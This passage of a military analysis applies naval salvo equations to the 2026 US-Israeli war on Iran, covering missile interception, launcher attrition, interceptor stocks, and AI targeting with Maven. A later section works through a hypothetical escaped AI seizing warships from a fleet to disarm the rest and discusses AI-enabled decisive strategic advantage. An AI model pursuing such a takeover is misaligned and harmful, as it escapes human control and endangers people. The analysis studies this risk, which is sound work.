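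Iran's claims became more specific in September, when the Revolutionary Guards said they had damaged a carrier and a destroyer and forced both to withdraw, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran claims missile strikes on US carrier, destroyer* (2026). CENTCOM said both ships had evaded the missiles. A few days later the Guards claimed significant damage to two more destroyers, the *Delbert D. Black* and the *John Paul Jones*, but gave no details, according to Naval Today's *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers* (2026). CENTCOM described two attacks on a single warship, which it said evaded the missiles and stayed on patrol.

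The American denials are more believable than the Iranian claims, at least about whether a ship was put out of action, which is what matters in the model. A navy could keep quiet about minor damage, but it would struggle to hide a destroyer that could no longer fight. Still, an analyst can't estimate defensive power from the denials, because CENTCOM did not say in any of these statements how many missiles were fired.

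It is also unclear why the missiles did not hit. If a ship shot them down, that is evidence of its defensive power, but if they were going to miss anyway, as CENTCOM's account of 1 March implies, they show that Iran's striking power was low. The distinction matters when applying the result to another war, because the ship would have the same interceptors but face a different enemy's missiles.

### Counting missiles stopped, not percentages

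Most of these records lead to a percentage of missiles stopped, but the equations need the number that each ship can stop. Cares's 275 simulated battles between frigates show how different the two can be. In the battles where both sides fired, the frigates shot down 526 of 1,500 missiles, or 35 per cent, and Cares multiplied this by the four missiles in one ship's salvo to get the 1.40 interceptions per frigate that he put into the equations. His records also break the figure down by the size of the attack:

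| Frigates defending | Missiles fired at them | Shot down on average | Share shot down | Shot down per frigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.46 | 37% | 1.46 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.40 | 18% | 1.40 |
| 1 | 12 | 1.56 | 13% | 1.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.42 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 2 | 12 | 2.96 | 25% | 1.48 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.32 | 83% | 1.11 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.04 | 51% | 1.35 |

The share of missiles shot down varied from 13 to 83 per cent, while the number shot down per frigate stayed between 1.1 and 1.6. An analyst who had seen only three frigates facing four missiles might conclude that these ships stop 83 per cent of the missiles fired at them. The analyst would then expect one frigate facing 12 missiles to stop ten, when in the simulation it stopped 1.56.

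A perfect record against small attacks therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how many missiles a ship can stop. A destroyer that has stopped every missile in salvoes of three can stop at least three, and may be able to stop many more. The Red Sea attacks provide such a minimum. Decoys that fool a whole type of missile, as Israel's chaff seems to have done in 1973, are an exception.

### Reproducing a battle and predicting one

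Even good averages are not enough to forecast a battle with the model. In *The development of a naval battle model and its validation*, Beall (1990) could match the results of fourteen battles, none of which involved missiles, only by using inputs taken from the battles themselves. Nobody has those inputs in advance. Hughes notes that in many cases the weapons hit less often than expected, so an analyst who relied on their expected accuracy would have overestimated the damage.

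Beall's test supports a more modest use of the model, comparing plans. He used it to rerun the 1942 Battle of Savo Island, a heavy American defeat, with different American tactics. The results showed weaknesses in the American plan and suggested tactics with a better chance of success. According to Hughes, the Japanese would have had the advantage even without surprise. Such a comparison is less sensitive to bad inputs than a forecast, because an error in the accuracy of Japanese torpedoes, for example, affects every plan.

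### The example with low and high defences

The standard example has four ships on each side, with 4 accurate missiles per ship. Schulte's figures for alert ships give a low interception rate of 46 per cent and a middle one of 68. For a high rate, 95 per cent allows for the recent American successes without assuming that nothing will ever get through. Against 16 missiles, these rates mean that each ship stops 1.8, 2.7 or 3.8. The table shows what Blue's first salvo does, both for ships that survive until the third hit and for frigates with a staying power of 1.5:

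| Share of missiles Red stops | Red ships lost, staying power 3 | Blue ships needed to disarm Red | Red ships lost, staying power 1.5 | Blue ships needed to disarm Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Red unready) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 46% | 2.90 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 68% | 1.71 | 6 | 3.41 | 5 |
| 95% | 0.27 | 7 | 0.53 | 6 |

The same 16 missiles disable a quarter of a ship or the whole fleet, depending on the defence. The value of striking first varies as much. If Blue has the same defences as an alert Red and fires first, it can stop everything that Red's survivors fire back, so Blue saves the ships it would have lost in a simultaneous exchange. With a staying power of 3, Blue saves 2.90 ships at the low rate and 0.27 at the high one.

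The high interception rate is also the easiest to misuse. Suppose each Blue ship fires 8 accurate missiles instead of 4. An analyst who assumes that Red still stops 95 per cent of them will expect Red to lose about half a ship. But if each Red ship can stop only 3.8 missiles, about 17 of the 32 get through, which is more than the 12 hits needed to disable all four ships.

Misleading estimates often look precise. One might state that modern defences stop 95 per cent of missiles, so a first strike on four destroyers would disable a quarter of a ship. This leaves out how many missiles the defences have faced at once, who fired them, and whether the ships were expecting an attack. A claim that four ships would save 2.9 ships by firing first is no better, because it depends on a hit rate taken from 20 missiles.

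An estimate should give the low and high results with the inputs behind each, a separate result for a defender caught unready, and the input value at which the answer changes. In this example, if the ships have a staying power of 3, four Blue ships can disarm four Red ones only if each Red ship stops no more than one of the four missiles aimed at it, or 25 per cent. With a staying power of 1.5, the limit is 2.5 missiles, or 63 per cent. Schulte's range of 46 to 68 per cent is well above the first limit, so the strike should fail against alert ships with a staying power of 3. The second limit falls inside his range, so for frigates his data don't show whether the strike would work.

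## Checking whether a successful first strike ends a war: Iran in 2026

The salvo equations cover a strike and the reply to it. They can show that Blue would destroy most of Red's force and suffer little in return, but the war may continue long afterward. The United States and Israel attacked Iran by surprise on 28 February 2026, with better sensors and much stronger forces, and destroyed most of Iran's larger warships within two weeks. In December 2026 the United States and Iran were still fighting over the Strait of Hormuz.

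### The opening strike

In the first 24 hours of the campaign, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets and the Israeli air force struck more than 750 others, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Ynet's *Why isn't every cluster missile intercepted* reports that about 200 aircraft flew in Israel's opening attack. Israeli security officials told Ynet that simultaneous strikes lasting about 40 seconds killed 40 senior Iranian officials. The Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, also died in the campaign.

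Most of the scouting took place beforehand. Israeli military intelligence spent months building a list of targets with CENTCOM. *How to Lose a Navy in 10 Days*, by Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, describes US target files that analysts refine over years, so that the hardest work is finished before anyone orders an attack. US planners also used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system discussed in the next section. The attackers' scouting effectiveness was probably close to 1 against anything that stayed where the files placed it.

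After the tenth day, the US campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. CSIS attributes this pace to the need to maintain aircraft and rest crews, and to the original target list probably running out, since analysts need time to find and check each new target.

### The loss of the navy

Iran has two navies, a regular one and one that belongs to the Revolutionary Guards. *The demise of the Iranian navies* (2026), by the defence publisher Janes, reports that satellite images showed nearly all of the regular navy's main warships docked at Bandar Abbas and Konarak, where the attackers struck them at the outset. Janes judged that by 5 March the attack had probably sunk or crippled four of the seven frigates. Another was in dry dock and one was away in the Caspian Sea. Both corvettes had sunk at Konarak. An American submarine sank the frigate *Dena* in the Indian Ocean after it took part in a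 fleet review in India.

The Guards' best ships were four fast Soleimani-class catamarans, each of about 600 tonnes and armed with six anti-ship missiles. The US military had destroyed all four by 11 March, as Binnie (2026) reported in *CENTCOM commander says all IRGCN Soleimani class destroyed*.

The total number of ships lost is less certain, because CENTCOM's announcements don't all count the same thing:

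| Date | CENTCOM's count |
|---|---|
| 5 March | More than 30 ships destroyed |
| 11 March | More than 60 ships struck |
| 1 April | More than 155 vessels damaged or destroyed |

A ship that has been hit may still be able to fight. CENTCOM said it hit the drone carrier *Shahid Bahman Bagheri*, a converted container ship, within hours of the start of the war. Five days later a satellite image appeared to show it still moving, and U.S. forces hit it again. CENTCOM's later ship totals probably include many small boats, and it did not make clear which of Iran's two navies they belonged to. There is better evidence that the main warships were destroyed, because Janes could check much of this against satellite images.

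Jensen reads the campaign as an application of Hughes's advice to fire effectively first. The attackers disrupted Iran's command, suppressed its air defences and hit any ships at sea that could retaliate immediately. They then struck ports, piers and munitions stores, which kept other ships from leaving and made the fleet harder to repair and rearm. The salvo equations leave out these later strikes because they include only the units that take part in the exchange.

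Jensen expected that Iran could still threaten merchant ships but would struggle against American convoys. He also asked whether counting ships was a distraction. Iran had planned for decades to close the strait with mines, drone boats and small craft. It was unclear whether the strikes had destroyed these or only driven them elsewhere.

### Iran's reply

Iran began firing back on the first day. The United Arab Emirates, which took more of the fire than any other Gulf state, detected 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones on 28 February, according to Binnie (2026), in *Gulf militaries claim air-defence success*. It said that it had intercepted 195 of the drones and all of the missiles except five, which fell into the sea. By 3 March it had detected 186 ballistic missiles and intercepted 172, as Binnie (2026) reported in *UAE reports more than 1,000 Iranian attacks*. Later counts, which Janes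 (2026) also published, cover the end of March:

| Date | Ballistic missiles fired at the Emirates |
|---|---|
| 28 February | 137 |
| 1 to 3 March | 49, or about 16 a day |
| 17 March | 10 |
| 28 March | 20 |
| 29 March | 16 |
| 30 March | 11 |
| 31 March | 8 |

By 31 March the Emirates had counted 433 ballistic missiles and 1,977 drones, and nearly a third of the missiles came on the first day.

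Analysts drew different conclusions from the Emirates' counts. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) cited the fall up to 14 March as evidence that the strikes had weakened Iran's ability to retaliate. Binnie's *Ballistic missile attacks on UAE remain steady* (2026) found no apparent reduction since the third day. Both are right, because almost all of the fall came in the first few days. The bombing went on for another month without driving the rate down much further, so the rapid fall was not caused by the gradual destruction of launchers over several weeks.

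The pattern was similar across all of Iran's targets. According to CSIS, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days. *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (Express Tribune, 2026) cites Bloomberg's count of at least 789 ballistic missiles by 13 March. If the two counts are comparable, Iran went from firing about 125 missiles a day to about 30. CENTCOM said missile and drone attacks had fallen by 80 per cent by then, and on 19 March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said they had fallen by 90 per cent.

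The Israeli military counted about 350 missiles fired at Israel in the first 20 days, more than 100 of them in the first two. It described the later rate as a handful a day. By its totals, the average after the second day was up to 14 a day, so the rate either took some time to drop to a handful or dropped less than the military described.

### Counting the launchers

Iran fires its ballistic missiles from vehicles, and the Israeli military estimated that it had about 470 of them when the war began. Estimates of how many the strikes put out of action varied little during March:

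| Date | Source of the estimate | Launchers out of action |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 March | Israeli military | 60% |
| 12 March | Israeli military | About two thirds |
| 13 March | Two Western assessments | 60% |
| 15 March | Israeli military | 70% |
| 19 March | Israeli air force | About 60% |
| Early April | Israeli military officials | 75–80% |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half |

The two estimates for early April come from Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues, in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Their sources attributed most of the gap to launchers trapped in tunnels by rubble, which the Israelis did not count as surviving but the American figure may have included.

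This is close to Hughes's distinction between a ship that is out of action and one that has sunk. If both estimates are right and the total is 470, Iran had permanently lost about 235 launchers, another 120 to 140 were stuck underground, and about 95 to 120 were ready to use. Israel's March count had a similar split. Of some 280 launchers destroyed or disabled, about 200 were destroyed, according to *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*.

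Trapping a launcher is as effective as destroying it in a single exchange, but crews can dig it out over a longer war. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reported that US intelligence assessments from early May found Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait. The fighting had been paused for about a month by then.

Launches also fell by more than the number of working launchers did. If 60 per cent of the launchers were out of action and launches fell by 80 to 90 per cent, as in the American figures, each surviving launcher fired only a quarter to a half as often as before. CSIS suggests that strikes on Iran's leaders may have disrupted its command, and that Iran may also have been saving missiles and launchers. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Bloomberg it was quite possible that Iran was preserving its launchers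 by firing missiles less often and relying more on drones.

A count of launches cannot separate these causes, because it depends on both what Iran could fire and what it chose to fire. The Soufan Center (2026) points out that Pentagon officials cited the number of missiles and drones Iran launched, while intelligence agencies estimated how many remained. By late March, American intelligence was sure that it could count only about a third of Iran's missiles as destroyed (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*). Another third were probably damaged or buried.

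### Why the ships were easier to destroy

A ship in port has almost every weakness in the model. The attacker knows where it is, so the attacker's scouting effectiveness is close to 1. If the crew is not expecting an attack, the ship's readiness is close to 0. Schulte's curve gives a 600-ton ship, such as a Soleimani-class catamaran, a staying power of about 0.8 hits, so a single hit should put it out of action. Disabling 60 such ships would therefore take about 60 accurate weapons, and the United States struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day.

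Each of those hits could also remove a lot of striking power. A Soleimani-class ship carried six anti-ship missiles, so one bomb could destroy all six if they were on board. Another of the Guards' missile ships, the *Abu Mahdi al-Muhandis*, was in port without its anti-ship missiles when it was hit, so sinking it did nothing to reduce Iran's immediate reply.

A launcher in a tunnel is vulnerable mainly when it comes out to fire. Suppose each launch gives aircraft a one-in-ten chance of destroying the launcher. If Iran fires 125 missiles a day, it loses about 12 launchers a day, and the 190 or so that survived the first week would last about two weeks. If it fires 20 a day, it loses two launchers a day, and they would last about three months. Slower fire does less damage but preserves the launchers, which would explain why the share destroyed hardly changed between early and mid-March.

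The attackers' other option was to bomb the tunnel entrances and the bulldozers that Iran used to reopen them. This resembles the area fire described earlier, and the attackers have to repeat it whenever the defender digs a launcher out.

Drones are also hard to eliminate because each one is its own missile. An attacker who finds one removes only that one, unless he finds where Iran stores them. US intelligence estimated in early April that Iran still had thousands of drones, about half the number it started with.

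Some weapons survived because the attackers gave them low priority. Britzky and colleagues' sources believed that much of Iran's stock of coastal cruise missiles, which threaten ships in the strait, was intact. The air campaign had concentrated on weapons that could reach American allies. The sources also estimated that the Guards' navy retained about half its original capability, with hundreds and possibly thousands of small boats and drone boats left. An attacker with limited aircraft has to choose which counterattacks to prevent, and the United States and Israel mostly chose to prevent missile attacks on bases and cities.

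### The comparison with June 2025

Israel had used a similar approach against Iran's missiles eight months earlier, in a twelve-day war. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* describes how Israel gained control of the air, then attacked launchers as they left their tunnels and sealed the entrances behind them. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers. Iran fired about 500 missiles, and analysts have identified only 50 to 60 impacts.

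The institute attributes the low number of impacts partly to extra American interceptors and partly to the small, badly coordinated salvoes that Iran could manage with its launchers trapped. Iran's salvo on 1 October 2024 was more effective. It fired a large number of ballistic missiles together, mostly at Nevatim air base, and gave the defenders no time to reload. In total, 44 or 45 missiles landed in Israel, 32 of them at Nevatim. Nearly as many missiles got through in that one attack as in twelve days of scattered fire the following June.

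The model predicts this because a defence subtracts a number of missiles from each salvo. An attack on launchers can therefore protect a city even if it destroys few missiles, provided it makes each salvo small enough for the defence to handle. Salvo size also affects how to read the 2026 interception rates. The Israeli military reported that it stopped about 90 per cent of missiles, up from 80 per cent in June 2025. Some Gulf states claimed 80 to 90 per cent, which CSIS could not verify. These rates come mostly from small salvoes, so they have the same weakness as the Red Sea record.

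The improvement in Israel's rate may also come partly from how missiles were counted. If 50 to 60 of about 500 missiles landed in June 2025, close to 90 per cent failed to get through that time as well, though some of these may have malfunctioned.

By the Israeli military's count, Iran launched about 550 missiles at Israel in twelve days in 2025 and about 350 in twenty days in 2026. The drop does not mean that Iran had fewer missiles to fire, because in 2026 it was also firing at the Gulf states. By 13 March it had launched 789 in total, more than in the whole of the 2025 war.

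The Foreign Policy Research Institute concluded from the June 2025 war that Iran's tunnels had failed, because they left launchers trapped inside or exposed as they came out. After the 2026 campaign, Britzky and colleagues' sources named the tunnels as a primary reason why the strikes had not destroyed more. These judgements concern different uses of the tunnels, which were a poor way to deliver one large salvo but a good way to keep missiles for later. Delivering a large salvo matters more in a war that ends after twelve days, while keeping missiles matters more in one that lasts nine months.

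### Running down the interceptors

The salvo equations ignore ammunition stocks, which matter a great deal in a long war. According to American officials, the United States used more than 150 THAAD interceptors, which stop ballistic missiles at high altitude, in the June 2025 war. This was about a quarter of those it had bought since 2010.

CSIS's *Last Rounds* estimated that the United States fired at least 45 per cent of its Patriot interceptors and 53 per cent of its THAADs in the first 39 days of the 2026 war, according to Responsible Statecraft's summary. The highest estimate was that it had fired 290 of about 360 THAADs. CSIS thought the United States had enough missiles left to continue this war under any plausible scenario, and that the real danger lay in a future war.

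Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that in late July, after fighting had resumed, CSIS estimated that 759 to 827 Patriots remained, about a third of the prewar number, along with 234 to 278 of 452 THAADs. The new THAAD figures imply that the United States had used about 174 to 218, fewer than the highest estimate in April, and had started with more than CSIS had thought. Stocks are secret, and these revisions show how uncertain the estimates are. Even so, CSIS warned that the shortage might force the United States and its partners to take more risks in deciding which missiles to stop.

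Iran's missile stock is even harder to estimate. In November US officials put it at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles and said even the lower figure was over half the prewar stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026) adds that the officials called this a low-confidence assessment.

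The higher figure is hard to believe. Israel's largest estimate of the pre-war stock was also 2,500, and Iran had fired at least 789 by mid-March. Bloomberg reported an intelligence estimate that Iran can build about 50 a month, which would have replaced about 400 since then. Even if the strikes had destroyed none, Iran would have about 2,100 left, so either it started with more than Israel thought or it now has fewer than 2,500.

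On these figures, Iran still had more missiles in November than the roughly 1,000 to 1,100 Patriot and THAAD interceptors the United States had in July. The comparison is rough, because Israel and the Gulf states have interceptors of their own and Iran could not launch all its missiles at once. But the trend favours Iran, which could add about 600 missiles in a year, while CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that Patriot and THAAD stocks will take three years or more to recover. Jensen writes that the side that can produce more salvoes over time tends to win a contest of attrition, which makes defence and supply especially important.

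### What the strike achieved

The attack succeeded as an exchange of fire. Iran lost its main warships before they could fight together. Its missile fire fell by at least three quarters within two weeks, and its salvoes became small enough for the defences to stop most of them. The Israeli military said it had destroyed about 85 per cent of Iran's surface-to-air missile systems by the twentieth day. Control of the air let American aircraft fly close to their targets and drop bombs that cost less than $100,000 each. The opening attacks had relied on long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each.

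Iran still retaliated with drones and missiles that hit energy facilities in the Gulf, and a drone strike in Kuwait killed six American soldiers. The first strike fell far short of disarming Iran, even though the attackers had prepared for months and faced little opposition in the air.

The campaign lasted 39 days before the first ceasefire, and nobody can test whether a longer one would have ended the war. President Trump said in December that the United States could end the war very quickly. But in early April, when he expected to finish in two or three weeks, one of Britzky and colleagues' sources, who had seen the intelligence, called that goal unrealistic because Iran had so much left to use.

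### What it left undone

Iran could keep much of its bargaining power without defeating the US Navy, because it only had to make the Strait of Hormuz dangerous enough for shipowners to stay away. In peacetime about a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas passes through the strait. Tankers have no defences of their own, and in Schulte's data missiles hit such ships nine times out of ten. A threat can also work without a hit, as the German torpedoes did at Jutland.

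Janes predicted in the first week that Iran would very likely need missiles, drones and drone boats to keep the strait closed, and Iran still had all three. According to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026), by late June, after an on-and-off ceasefire that began on 8 April, the Gulf states had lost faith in American protection, which gave Iran an advantage as it asserted control of the strait. Iran and the United States had signed a memorandum in mid-June meant to lead to a settlement, but it broke down in early July.

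In mid-July the United States reimposed a blockade of Iranian ports over Iran's attacks on ships, and Iran struck countries that hosted American forces (Arab News, *US reimposes its blockade on Iran after Tehran's attacks on ships*, 2026). Later that month an Iranian missile strike on an air base in Jordan killed three American troops. *Iran Missile Threat Persists After US-Israeli Strikes* (2026), a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that Iran had reopened tunnel entrances and resumed launching from some of its sites. Hegseth acknowledged that Iran could still strike.

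Fighting started again at the end of August after about a month of relative calm. In early September Iran fired ballistic missiles at an American carrier and a destroyer, and the US military struck three Iranian oil tankers, according to Vahdat, Ezzidin and Anna (2026), in *U.S. strikes 3 Iranian oil tankers after saying warships were targeted*. Iran's state broadcaster said that Iran targeted three oil tankers and three American vessels in response. Danny Citrinowicz, an Iran specialist at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, saw the attack on the carrier, which came six months after Iran lost its navy, as a sign that Iran was becoming more willing to take risks.

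The opening strike had also removed many of the people who might have agreed to end the war. The new hard-line leaders signalled that they were ready to hold out, while Iran's elected government said it favoured a negotiated end. No one can know whether the old leadership would have settled sooner. The model tracks how many units can still fight and has no term for either side's willingness to stop fighting.

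### The war in December 2026

By early December the fighting was mostly at sea. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that the US blockade had turned back or redirected 163 vessels, and that Trump called it the best blockade in naval history, achieved "without even using major force". Iran claimed almost daily that tankers were hitting mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The US military said the international route was free of mines, and independent monitors had trouble confirming Iran's claims.

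CENTCOM said on 4 December that it had destroyed two Iranian mine-laying drones within a week. It also said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying two billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf in recent months, CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported. Jensen's March forecast that Iran would struggle against convoys has therefore held up fairly well, although tankers were still being attacked that week and the escorts were expensive.

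Neither side had accepted the other's terms. Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes on Iran once it had formed a new government.

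## Translating an AI lead into the model's terms

The attackers in Iran used AI to help choose targets, but they also controlled the air and had prepared for months, so the campaign alone is not enough to tell how much the AI contributed. The salvo model can help separate these advantages. AI can improve a first strike by changing a term in the disarming ratio or by letting one side launch sooner, but the model's arithmetic limits most of these gains.

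### A state with a lead, and an AI on its own

In predictions of a first strike won through AI, the attacker is either a state whose AI is far ahead of its rivals' or an AI system that has escaped its operators' control and pursues its own goals. Most of these predictions rely on the assumption of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first state or company with a superintelligence to overwhelm everyone else easily. Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" expect equally powerful AI but doubt that anyone could control it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a state with a decisive lead could put itself at the top of a world hierarchy,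 and that an escaped AI might take that place instead.

AI changes how well a state uses the ships, missiles and crews it already has, but an AI acting for itself starts with none of these. Its striking power is zero, so even perfect knowledge of the enemy's position would not let it attack. It would first have to take control of weapons, persuade or pay people to use theirs, or disable the enemy's weapons.

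Suppose the AI takes over some of a fleet of eight ships like those in the standard example. Each captured ship strengthens its force and weakens the defenders'. If the other crews are alert, the AI needs five ships to disarm the remaining three. If nobody expects a sister ship to open fire, four are enough, and even three would disable four of the other five with their 12 missiles. The last ship could then reply with only 4 missiles against defences that stop 6. The example assumes that the AI can operate the ships without their crews, which is a demanding assumption for warships but less so for a swarm of drones.

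In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale proposes asking what materials each route to such an advantage needs, and how long the attacker must control the AI to take that route. A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer. A state can wait years for its factories, but an employee who controls an AI for a few hours cannot, and neither can an AI hiding from its operators.

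Pimpale also separates capabilities that work when everyone knows about them from those that work only in secret. A state can announce a new weapon and use it as a threat, but a drone swarm hidden in an AI laboratory loses its value once the government finds out, so its owner can gain from it only by using it.

### What AI can change in the disarming ratio

With scouting and surprise included, Blue can disarm Red if:

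B/A ≥ (w + δy) / (σβ)

Suppose Blue's scouting effectiveness is 0.5 at first, Red is fully alert, and the ships are otherwise those of the standard example:

| What AI gives Blue | Blue ships needed per Red ship |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.50 |
| Complete surprise | 1.50 |
| Perfect scouting | 1.25 |
| Perfect scouting and complete surprise | 0.75 |
| The same, and 8 missiles per ship instead of 4 | 0.38 |
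| The same, and warheads that do twice the damage | 0.19 |

AI can help most directly with scouting (σ), by combining data from many sensors to find ships and tell them from decoys. This gain stops when σ reaches its maximum of 1.

Blue could lower Red's readiness with jamming, deception or an attack on its networks. But attackers caught the *Sheffield*, the *Stark* and the *Moskva* unready without AI, so AI may help the defender more than the attacker here. A system that watched the radar without tiring and switched on the defences would have helped all three ships, even if the attacker had better AI.

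Software can also make more missiles accurate. In Schulte's records, an unopposed missile had an 83 per cent chance of hitting, so perfect accuracy would add about a fifth to striking power. The gain is much larger when software overcomes a countermeasure that defeats a whole type of missile. At Latakia, Styx missiles that could distinguish boats from chaff would have raised the Syrians' striking power from zero to as much as eight.

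Better aim at a ship's weak points, or a better warhead, would reduce the number of hits needed to put the ship out of action. Halving that number halves the ratio when Red is completely surprised, but lowers it only slightly when Red's ships are alert and have strong defences. For the heavily armed ships that stop 18 missiles and go out of action at the second hit, a warhead that needed only one hit would lower the ratio from 1 to 0.95.

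Better defences for Blue would not change the disarming ratio, but they would help if Blue could accept return fire. If each Blue ship in the standard example could stop 4 missiles instead of 2, Blue could escape unharmed with 0.71 ships per Red ship instead of 0.91. With enough interceptors, Blue would not need to strike first.

### Going below the floor

With perfect scouting and complete surprise, the disarming ratio falls to its minimum, w/β. Blue still needs at least w accurate missiles for every Red ship, however much it knows.

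In the standard example, four Blue ships have 16 missiles and can disarm five Red ships. Disarming 16 Red ships would take 48 missiles. Blue could build eight more ships, fit each of its four ships with 12 missiles, or develop a warhead that disables a ship with one hit. Each option takes research, production or both. Every ship Red adds raises the requirement by three missiles.

AI might shorten the research a great deal, but James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that it would shorten production and adoption as much. In his example, an AI has a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, but people still have to set up factories and production processes, and armed forces have to learn to use the drones. At each stage, organisations with conflicting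 interests have to agree on thousands of small decisions. Fearon therefore suspects that the greatest military benefit would go to whichever country used AI to make its defence industry much more productive.

Although the United States is home to leading AI companies, CSIS expects the country to take three years or more to rebuild its stocks of Patriot and THAAD interceptors. That forecast is about today's factories. If robots could build and run new factories, the number of ships and the missiles per ship might both rise quickly, and the floor would no longer be much of an obstacle.

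Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that the world will likely see a century of technological progress in a decade if companies keep scaling up AI. At that rate, a weapon that would have taken ten years to develop would take one. A year is still long enough for a rival to disperse its ships or buy decoys, if it knows the weapon is coming.

### Deciding faster

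AI may also shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. Blue's strike goes unanswered only if it lands before Red launches, so the outcome depends on when each side detects the other, how long each takes to decide, and how long Blue's missiles fly. Red never fires if:

Red's detection time + Red's decision time > Blue's detection time + Blue's decision time + flight time

The decision time here includes everything between detecting the enemy and launching. In the cases below, Blue detects Red at minute 0:

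| Red detects Blue at minute | Red decides in | Blue decides in | Missiles fly for | Blue's salvo lands at minute | Red's launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 21 | Never |
| 0 | 15 minutes | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 21 | Minute 15 |
| 0 | 15 minutes | No time | 20 minutes | 20 | Minute 15 |
| 0 | 15 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 11 | Never |
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 minute | 20 minutes | 21 | Never |

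If Red takes 30 minutes to decide, Blue's quick decision lets it win the exchange before Red can fire. If Red takes 15, both sides fire, even if Blue decides instantly. Red can therefore be slower than Blue and still fire back, as long as it decides in less time than Blue's missiles take to arrive.

Blue can beat the faster Red if its missiles arrive in 10 minutes, either because they fly twice as fast or because Blue launches them from half the distance. It can also win by detecting Red 10 minutes before Red detects it. Once Blue's decisions take only a minute or two, better missiles and earlier detection help more than even faster decisions.

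Red gets a second chance to reply if it detects the missiles in flight. If its radar picks them up five minutes before they land, a crew that can fire within four minutes will still launch its salvo, provided it knows roughly where Blue is. A surprise attack has to leave Red too little warning as well as too little time to decide.

Blue's whole salvo also has to arrive together. In Iran the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which is very fast for a campaign but far too slow for a single salvo. A launcher struck in the twentieth hour had most of a day to fire before it was hit.

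Fast decisions are most useful against targets that move. Suppose a missile launcher changes its hiding place every 40 minutes, Blue sights it at a random moment, and Blue's missile cannot change course after launch. If Blue takes 30 minutes to decide and the missile flies for 20, the launcher has always moved before the missile arrives. If Blue decides in 1 minute, the launcher is still there 48 per cent of the time, which is a large gain in scouting effectiveness.

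An instant decision would raise the figure only to 50 per cent. A one-minute decision combined with a 10-minute flight time would raise it to 73 per cent. Red can cancel the whole gain by moving the launcher every 20 minutes, although a launcher that keeps moving is easier to see and has less time to prepare a launch.

### What Maven did in Iran

The US military's main AI targeting tool is the Maven Smart System, built on software from the American company Palantir. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that it analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing people familiar with the operations, reports that Israeli forces also used it.

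Less than two weeks into the war, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI tools were helping American leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, contrasts this remark with what followed. The remark fits the Iranian warships that the attackers caught in port, but not Iran's missile forces, which fired back within hours.

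Maven probably did more to speed up work on the target list than to lengthen it, since analysts had prepared many of the files over years. Nobody has published an estimate of what the campaign would have achieved without Maven. In July Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list "had been mostly exhausted", but Iran was still firing missiles that month. The United States had run short of targets it could find before Iran ran short of weapons, so the remaining problem was scouting, which processing the list faster could not solve.

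Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible. He thinks leaders have mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for victory. Counting targets struck makes that mistake easier because a hidden launcher and an empty building each count as one.

### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

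*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the most detailed account of the cause, which officials familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation gave to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Satellite images showed that the school had a playground and that walls and separate entrances now divided it from the base. Some analysts had noticed these changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database.

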